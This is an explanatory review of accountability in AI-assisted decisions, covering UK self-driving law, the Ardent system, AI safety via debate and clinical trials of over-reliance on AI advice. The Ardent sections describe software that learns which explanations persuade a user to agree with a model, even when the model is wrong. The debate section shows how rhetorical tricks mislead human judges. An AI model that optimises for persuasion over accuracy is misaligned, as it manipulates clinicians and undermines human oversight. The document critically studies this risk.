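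A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it and ready to intervene at once. In its safety principles, the government must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must show it has the money, competence and good repute for the role.

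The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive and must respond when the car signals them to take over. When the time allowed for this runs out, they are legally the driver again. A robotaxi with nobody in that role needs a licensed operator.

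If the car runs a red light, the regulator can order the company to make changes, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, preferred regulatory penalties to prosecuting a company as if it were a bad driver. This approach encourages companies to find and fix faults, but a bereaved family may find it unsatisfying that no one stands trial for a death for which a human driver would have been prosecuted.

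The Act makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it had to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury, and prosecutors can charge individuals within the company. These offences target conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first written report.

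The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation separately. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and may then claim the money back from the manufacturer. In Britain, the man beside the van would not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer would take on that dispute, with more money and more experience of such claims than he has.

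The British Act would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity, because both were supposed to watch the road throughout. Its most relevant provisions for supervised cars are about marketing. They make it an offence to use restricted terms, or to communicate in a way likely to make people think that a car can drive itself, when the car has no authorisation. Tesla's video about a driver who was "only there for legal reasons" would be an obvious candidate.

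The full scheme is not yet in force because much of it depends on further regulations. The government aims to complete it in the second half of 2027. In 2025, the government brought forward the planned start of small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, under a separate permit system.

### Information, burden of proof or a named party?

The AI Act's disclosure rules can prevent an injury, because a hospital that reads poor test results may decide not to buy the system. However, they work only if someone reads the information and has the power to act on it. The liability directive doesn't depend on anyone reading the information, and it also covers harms that nobody thought to include in the instructions, but it helps only after someone has been hurt and has found the money and energy to sue.

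Naming the responsible party in advance spares victims the most trouble and directly addresses Bovens's problem of many hands. It works for the Level 3 car because engineers can say fairly precisely when the system is driving, and a recorder can confirm it. With the sepsis alarm, the nurse, the doctor and the software all contribute to the same decision over several hours, so nobody can log the moment when responsibility passed from one to another. Lawmakers could still make hospitals or their insurers pay first for injuries involving decision support, as motor insurers do in Britain, and leave them to recover the money from the software company. This would not require giving doctors immunity, which would be hard to justify while they still make the final decision.

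## Ardent: a system that learns which explanations convince its user

US and European rules often leave the final decision to a person but say little about how software should present its advice to that person. In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) proposed a method for presenting such advice, with clinical decision support and quasi-autonomous vehicles in mind. They say it addresses "transparency and accountability concerns". Under this method, a form of explanation-based collaboration, a human makes every decision and the model may influence it only by recommending and explaining. Their program, Ardent (from "argumentative decision support"), learns which explanations lead a particular person to accept the model's advice.

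### Three parts and four situations

Ardent is a meta-system that chooses which explanations of a support model's proposed actions a human sees. The support model does the same task as the human, but only the human can act. Developers could attach Ardent to any support model.

The design relies on humans and models making different mistakes. A model can detect patterns that people miss, yet fail on a case that any person would find easy. On a given case, either, both, or neither may be right. Chan and colleagues describe what an ideal meta-system would do in each situation.

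| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | They agree, so no explanation is needed | Encourage the human to ignore the model |
| **Human wrong** | Persuade the human to follow the model | Little guidance is possible |

Nobody knows at the time which situation applies, and Ardent does not try to find out. It deals with cases where the human and the model disagree, and treats them all alike. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes either the human or the model is right. That is always true when there are only two options, but with ten possible diagnoses both may be wrong.

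### One case from start to finish

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough.

1. The case arrives, with the patient's record and test results.
2. The doctor enters an intended action: send the patient home.
3. The model proposes an action: order a scan.
4. Ardent shows explanations of the model's proposal one at a time, in an order it has chosen, for as long as the doctor asks for more.
5. The doctor ends the exchange and takes a final action, which may be the intended one, the proposed one or something else.

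Some evidence supports making people commit to an answer before they see the software's advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tried this and two similar methods. The methods slightly reduced over-reliance on the software but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

### How an explanation changes a belief

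To learn from the doctor's choices, Ardent needs a theory of how explanations affect people. Chan and colleagues assume that a person holds a degree of belief in each possible action and updates it after every explanation:

*b*(*t*+1)[*a*] ∝ *b*(*t*)[*a*] · *t* · *q*[*e*, *x*, *a*]

Here *b*(*t*)[*a*] is the person's belief, just before explanation *t*, that action *a* is right. The quantity *q*[*e*, *x*, *a*] is how likely the person thinks they would be to see this explanation if *a* were right, where *e* is the type of explanation and *x* is the case. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every action, then divides each result by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

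The factor *t* is the same for every action, so it cancels in that division. The rest is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence.

Suppose a doctor is evenly split between treating a patient and not treating, and an explanation has a *q* of 10 for treating and 1 for not treating. The products are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the doctor's belief in treating becomes 5 ÷ 5.5, or 10/11 (about 91%). If the doctor had started out 99% sure that the patient needs no treatment, the same explanation would have raised their belief in treating only from 1% to 9%.

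Chan and colleagues assume that people then choose each action with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the first doctor treats about 91% of such patients. The formula also counts every explanation as new evidence. A second coloured map with the same *q* would raise the first doctor's belief from 91% to 99%, even if it highlighted the same part of the scan, though real doctors would probably notice the repetition.

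### How Ardent learns what works

Each person's *q* values are unknown at first. Some earlier systems asked people to rate explanations, but Chan and colleagues argue that an explanation people call clear may not change what they do. Ardent therefore learns only from the final action. This makes learning harder because, if a doctor looks at three explanations and then accepts the proposal, Ardent cannot observe which one was responsible and has to infer it from many cases.

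Ardent must also choose between showing the explanation that has worked best so far and trying another that might work better. It balances the two using a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a large collection of guesses about the person's *q* values, each weighted by how plausible it is. For each new case, it draws one guess at random, favouring the more plausible ones, and orders the explanations as if that guess were true. The guesses differ widely at first, so Ardent tries many orders, but they become similar as evidence builds up, and the order settles.

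The collection of guesses is called a particle filter. After each decision, Ardent gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it well. It then makes a new collection by copying guesses in proportion to their weight and altering each copy slightly.

In a simplified example, Ardent starts with two equally weighted guesses about a doctor. Under guess A, past cases convince the doctor (*q* = 10 for the proposed action), while under guess B they make no difference (*q* = 1). The doctor is undecided, looks at a past case and accepts the proposal. The probability of that outcome was 91% under guess A and 50% under guess B, so A's weight rises from 50% to about 65%. A second acceptance raises it to 77%. If the doctor had refused the first proposal, A's weight would have fallen to 15%.

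In simulations, Ardent needed about 1,000 guesses before it could reliably beat a random order of explanations. A hospital could give it a head start by supplying records of earlier decisions made with random explanations.

### A simulated clinic

Chan and colleagues first tested Ardent on simulated clinicians and two groups of patients. Patients in the easy group are usually healthy and need no treatment. Those in the hard group need treatment, but the clinician's decisions about them are no better than chance. Unlike the clinician, the model does better on hard patients than on easy ones. One of the two available explanations can persuade the clinician to treat a hard patient and has a *q* of 10 in that case, while every other *q* is 1.

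| Who decides | Accuracy, easy patients | Accuracy, hard patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90% | 50% |
| Model alone | 50% | 90% |
| Clinician with random explanations | 90% | 75% |
| Clinician with the convincing explanation every time | 90% | 95% |
| Clinician with Ardent | 90% | 75%, rising to 95% |

Ardent quickly learned to show the convincing explanation first, but the 95% does not follow from the stated values. An undecided clinician who sees an explanation with a *q* of 10 reaches a belief of 10/11, so accuracy on hard patients should level off at about 91%. It would level off at 95% under a different rule, in which the clinician gets half of the patients right unaided and the model corrects 90% of the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9).

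The simulation also cannot test the main danger, which is that a clinician might abandon a correct decision because of a convincing explanation. Its one convincing explanation can only support treatment, which every hard patient needs. The test therefore shows that Ardent can learn what persuades someone, but not that persuading them is safe.

### Seventy hard pictures

The test on real people used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry photographs in ten categories such as trucks, frogs and cats. Most are easy for people and models to classify, so Chan and colleagues chose 70 pictures, including many that people or models often get wrong. They recruited 32 volunteers from their own institution.

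Participants first said what they thought a picture showed, then saw the model's answer. While unconvinced, they could click through explanations of five types:

- two kinds of map showing which pixels influenced the model (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT)
- the most similar picture in the training data, as measured inside the model
- a mixture of training pictures that together resemble the new one (SimplEx)
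- the smallest patch that, if covered, would change the model's answer

In one example, a participant thought a picture showed a ginger cat, but the model classified it as a frog. The most similar training picture was a frog, which persuaded the participant that the model might be right.

Chan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw explanations in Ardent's order, the second saw them in random order, and the third saw only the type each participant had picked as a favourite at the start.

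| Who decides | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| Humans alone (first answers from all groups) | 72.5% ± 6.2 |
| Humans with their favourite explanation | 75.7% ± 4.0 |
| Humans with random explanations | 76.1% ± 3.8 |
| Humans with Ardent | 83.4% ± 5.0 |

People with Ardent got about 58 of the 70 pictures right, compared with 53 in the random group. They also viewed 31.4% fewer explanations on average. The random group viewed fewer explanations over time too, probably because they were tired.

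The gain is large given that the model did worse than the participants. But each group had only about 11 people, and the published results don't separate the pictures the model got right from those it got wrong. The model was right on exactly half of the pictures, so the 83.4% is the average of participants' accuracy on the two halves. Even if they got every picture right where the model was right, they must have got at least about 67% right where it was wrong, so Ardent's users still rejected most of the model's bad advice.

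The favourites did no better than a random order, although that group saw only one type of explanation. For one participant whose results Chan and colleagues show in detail, Ardent soon settled on the example-based methods. People differ in the explanations they want. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. All the users wanted information that would help them work with the system, and those who knew a lot about AI or were very keen on birds also wanted to know more about the system itself. The picture study suggests that software should not rely on stated preferences alone.

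### The persuasion objection

Chan and colleagues write that when the model is wrong, the explanations should reveal that its prediction is nonsense. But Ardent maximises the number of times the final action matches the model's proposal. If a doctor rejects bad advice, Ardent counts that as a failure and uses it to improve the order of its explanations for next time. Even when the model is wrong, Ardent leads with the explanations it predicts will convince that doctor.

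If Ardent had achieved its goal of getting participants in the picture study to agree with the model every time, their accuracy would have fallen from 72.5% to the model's 50%. If Ardent had been used with Epic's first sepsis model, it would mostly have produced arguments for accepting false alarms.

The best defence of Ardent is that it can only choose among established explanation methods, which are supposed to reveal something about the model, and cannot invent arguments. If the model labels a photograph of a cat as a frog and the most similar training picture looks nothing like the photograph, the participant learns not to trust the answer. When wrong answers have visibly worse explanations than right ones, rewarding agreement also rewards accuracy.

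That condition probably held for the pictures, because people know what a frog looks like. It is much less likely to hold on a ward, where a false sepsis alarm can come with the same reasons as a true one. Ardent doesn't measure faithfulness either, so it will rank a misleading explanation that convinces people above an accurate one that doesn't.

More recent experiments support the objection in part. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it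 was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling good predictions from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. With explanations, participants followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9% without them, and there was no measurable fall in how often they overrode wrong advice. The study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Unlike Ardent, neither experiment adapted its explanations to the individual, so a system that learns each person's weak points could have a larger effect in either direction.

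As a possible remedy, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the software is low. The hypothesis is that users will then reject good advice less often, without an equal rise in how often they accept bad advice.

### Rewarding right decisions instead of agreement

A more direct remedy is to choose explanations by whether they lead to correct decisions. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove itself, but participants chose the direction at each junction after seeing a suggestion and an explanation. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise them by irrelevant details in the explanation, such as a mention of the weather.

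An explanation could be a sentence, a picture with highlighted regions or a decision tree. The program recorded which type each person liked and which type they made mistakes with. When it predicted that the person was about to make a mistake, it favoured the type that had led to fewer mistakes. Otherwise, it favoured the type the person preferred. In a study of 60 people, participants accepted significantly more wrong advice when the program chose explanations by preference alone than when it used this balanced approach.

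However, the balanced approach did no better than always showing a sentence, and the participants were mostly students. The approach also requires knowing the correct turn, which is easy in a simulated city, but hospital staff may not learn for days whether a patient had sepsis, and sometimes they never do. Ardent's reward has the advantage of being available as soon as the doctor acts.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, reduce this problem by learning in advance from past cases with known answers. Their program decides whether a person should see the advice at all. For each kind of case, it estimates how often people go wrong without the advice and how often with it:

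value of showing the advice = error rate without it − error rate with it

If people get 30% of such cases wrong unaided and 20% wrong with the advice, the advice has a value of 10 percentage points and is worth showing. If the advice raises errors from 10% to 15%, the program withholds it. When the program may show advice only a limited number of times, it picks the cases with the highest value.

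This differs from showing advice whenever a case looks hard, because advice can make people less accurate on hard cases. In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. With advice on selected emails, accuracy was about 81%.

Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the program on 545 people, some of whom decided for themselves when to see the advice. With noisy photographs, people did better when the program decided (80% against 77%). With emails, the difference was not significant (82% against 83%). People followed the advice on emails 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% of the time when they had asked for it. Ardent may benefit from the same tendency, because its users ask for each explanation.

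A hospital could train such a program on old records, but clinicians would have to judge the same cases with and without the advice. The program also treats the advice as a single unit, so it would not choose between explanations.

### What the record could show an investigator

Chan and colleagues address accountability mainly by leaving the decision to a human. This gives a forum someone to question, but Uber's arrangement in Tempe did too, and prosecutors there charged only the operator. To learn, Ardent has to record the person's intended action, the explanations it showed and the final action. This record is a more useful contribution, though Chan and colleagues do not present it as one. It would make a good audit record if it also included the model's proposal and the time.

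Suppose that a hospital sent home a patient who should have stayed.

| Doctor's intention | Model's proposal | Final action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | Admit | Send home | The doctor rejected good advice |
| Admit | Send home | Send home | The software changed a correct decision |
| Send home | Send home | Send home | The software confirmed a mistake |

An ordinary log of advice and outcomes would look the same in the last two cases, since both doctors followed bad advice. Only the recorded intention shows that the doctor in the second case was right until the software intervened, and the list of explanations would show what changed the doctor's mind. A court could use these records to divide responsibility between the doctor and the developer, and a hospital could use them to count how often the software turned right decisions into wrong ones.

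A doctor who knows that a lawyer may later read the first impression they record has a reason to enter something cautious. Ardent's design doesn't oblige the developer or the hospital to keep the record or hand it over, so a law or contract would have to. Ardent's estimates of what persuades each doctor are also sensitive personal information, and the doctor has a good claim to see them.

Ardent does less for transparency. The explanations may help a doctor judge a single proposal, but the doctor is not told that Ardent ordered them by how likely they were to convince. If a hospital added a warning about a missing laboratory result to the explanations, doctors who saw it would probably accept the advice less often, and Ardent would learn to show the warning last. The FDA, by contrast, asks developers in its guidance to point out missing data. Hospitals would still need the model's error rates,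 and regulators would have to assess a product that presents the same advice differently to each user and keeps changing.

No published test of Ardent has yet included clinicians or drivers, the users Chan and colleagues had in mind. A radiologist might have time to click through several explanations, but a driver with two seconds to react would not have time for even one.

### Debate between two models

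Ardent lets the model argue, but only the human, who is also the judge, can argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposes a contest between two AI systems. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one said the most true and useful things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

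If that is true, a judge can settle questions that are far too large to check directly. Suppose one system gives a false total for about a million numbers. It must then give totals for the two halves, and its opponent picks the half that contains the error. After 20 rounds of this, the judge only has to check a single number. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP when a single system supplies the evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is thought to be much larger.

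Their first experiment used a program as the judge. It had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels, which two debating systems chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Human judges are easier to mislead than the theory assumes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim that framed what followed. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

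The true effect of such tricks may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. The study also had too few readers per trick to establish the effect of any one. Other studies that Liu and colleagues cite found that debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information. A second model arguing against a sepsis alert would at least give the nurse reasons to doubt it, which Ardent has no incentive to do.

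### Evidence for and against each option

Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, need not include a recommendation. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and so does Ardent, which also learns which arguments have persuaded its user.

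Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor explore each one. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor decides which diagnoses to examine, so the software is less likely to fix attention on a single answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

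This approach requires more of the doctor, and Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

The results so far are mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the software than people who got recommendations. Those shown the evidence were also slightly more likely to disregard the software when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions.

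### When the model can be corrected

With Ardent, a doctor can reject the model's advice but cannot tell the model why. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) argues that people and decision support software should be able to learn from each other's recommendations, a process it sums up as "Refute, Revise, Repeat".

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a formal protocol. Each side sends a prediction and an explanation, and the other side compares both with its own and replies with one of four labels.

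| Comparison | Reply |
|---|---|
| Both the prediction and the explanation agree | Ratify |
| Only one of them agrees, and the recipient changes its own view | Revise |
| Only one of them agrees, and the recipient keeps its own view | Refute |
| Neither agrees | Reject |

In one of their examples, a model predicts from a chest X-ray that a patient does not have Covid. Its explanation includes the low probability of cloudy areas in the lungs. A senior radiologist replies that the explanation omits a cloudy area in the upper right lung that is consistent with Covid. The radiologist has understood the explanation well enough to say what is wrong with it, and the developer gets a specific error to investigate. Ardent would have recorded only that the radiologist chose a different diagnosis. It would also miss the disagreement when a doctor accepts the right diagnosis but rejects the reasons for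 it.

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tried the protocol with a language model on 20 X-rays and on plans for making 20 drug molecules. In the drug test, the model and a chemist on the research team agreed almost immediately on 8 molecules, and on 7 more after some refutations and revisions.

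A model that accepts corrections can also accept bad ones. In the main experiments, the model changed its answer only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. When Mestha and colleagues dropped this check in sessions with two chemists, the model could accept what the chemists told it without getting better at the task. The X-ray test used a database of expert reports in place of a radiologist, so the database could refute the model but never revise its own answer.

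## Clinicians shown explanations of right and wrong advice

People who used Ardent rejected most of a model's bad advice about blurry photographs. Reading a chest X-ray is harder, yet criterion 4 of the FDA test relies on clinicians to spot bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help. They gave hospital clinicians models that were wrong for a reason the explanations showed, and seeing that reason hardly helped the clinicians spot the bad advice.

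### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could no longer keep blood oxygen or carbon dioxide at a safe level. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, and each needs different treatment. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. Each participant read nine cases online, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged separately whether the patient had each of the three diseases.

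To measure their baseline accuracy, the clinicians handled two cases without help. In six others they saw a model's ratings for the three diseases, and in one they got advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Real models can pick up similar shortcuts. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at lower risk.

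The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation along with the model's ratings, in the form of a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the ratings. With the biased models, the map highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones, which lose density with age and so reveal that a patient is old. Jabbour said the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

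| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73% baseline | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | About 76% |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points | About 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | About 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | About 64% |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with a biased model, and heat maps recovered only 2.2 of them, which was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, the loss from one judgement made with a biased model cancelled the gain from about four made with an accurate one (11.3 ÷ 2.9).

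When clinicians saw no heat maps, most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. On a ward, such a mistake might lead clinicians to give an 85-year-old with heart failure antibiotics for pneumonia and delay the right treatment.

The participants were younger than average for their profession, and their job was to treat patients rather than read X-rays. A radiologist might have been quicker to question a map that highlighted bone.

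### Specialists also follow wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads experienced clinicians too, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

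That experiment measured trust in suggestions shown without explanations. Another tested the effect of adding a heat map, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates it among the more reliable studies of explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

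### Do clinicians and models beat the better of the two?

A hospital could accept some errors of over-reliance if clinicians and models still achieved complementary performance, meaning that they did better together than either did alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for complementary performance in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments covered many kinds of work, including medicine, and each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

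To compare such different tasks, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The full formula for *g* also corrects for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

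Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. This time AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. The analysis draws on 420 papers, but only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone.

| | Studies up to 2023 | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against humans alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
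| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over humans alone |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In both periods, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

The 2024 analysis found an exception. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and the pair scored 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust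 the AI. Ardent's picture study, where people far outperformed the model, fits this pattern. The pattern is a problem for medicine, because hospitals have the most reason to buy models that are more accurate than their staff.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay less attention to them. In the newer analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Neither result settles whether explanations work, because both analyses compare experiments that differed in many other ways and pool every kind of explanation. If explanations make people accept more good advice and more bad advice, the two effects can also offset each other in an average.

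HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies, similarly reports that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieve everything their different strengths would allow. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. This last finding counts against Ardent's practice of asking the doctor to commit to an answer before seeing the model's.

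The clearest clinical example of complementary performance here did not depend on explanations. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate than physicians on easy images but less accurate on difficult ones. The researchers calculated that having the model read every image first and pass those it was unsure about to physicians would outperform either alone. No physician would then check the images the model was confident about, so the hospital or the developer would have to answer for errors on those images.

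### Written reasons from language models

Unlike a heat map, a language model can write out its reasons in terms a doctor already uses.

Early trials tested the overall effect of access to a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

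Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Because physicians received the model's answers and reasons together, these trials can't show what the reasons contributed.

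Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked them all to diagnose the same 20 published cases. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
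|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

When the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct.

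Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format. However, this analysis had fewer cases, and another that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favoured the step-by-step format. The reasoning may have helped radiologists mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses.

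The five-item list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. Miller's evaluative AI also presents several diagnoses, but includes the evidence against each one. The comparison of formats rests on few errors, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

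Many medical chatbots now cite their sources, which gives doctors something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether doctors can use these citations to tell good answers from bad. They built an assistant that finds and cites passages from dermatology guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's choice, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their answer.

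Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The assistant alone answered about 87.5% of the same questions correctly, so physicians using it were again less accurate than the assistant alone.

What the physicians thought of the citations was closely linked to what they did next.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
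|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were therefore good at rejecting wrong answers that looked unsupported, but bad at it when the answers looked supported. The citations were still informative. On questions that three physicians had rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But most of the physicians had seen support for 11 of its 24 wrong answers on those questions. A passage can seem to support an answer because it covers the right disease and drug, yet not establish that the answer is correct.

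The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the study didn't randomly assign physicians to good or bad citations. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more willing to see support in a passage. The study also had no group without citations, so we can't tell how often the same physicians would have accepted a wrong answer shown without them. Two other studies had similar results, though. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. *AI Consilium* cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made physicians agree more often with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained quite a few errors.

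### Planted errors and trained doctors

Doctors might check advice more carefully if they were taught how these models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

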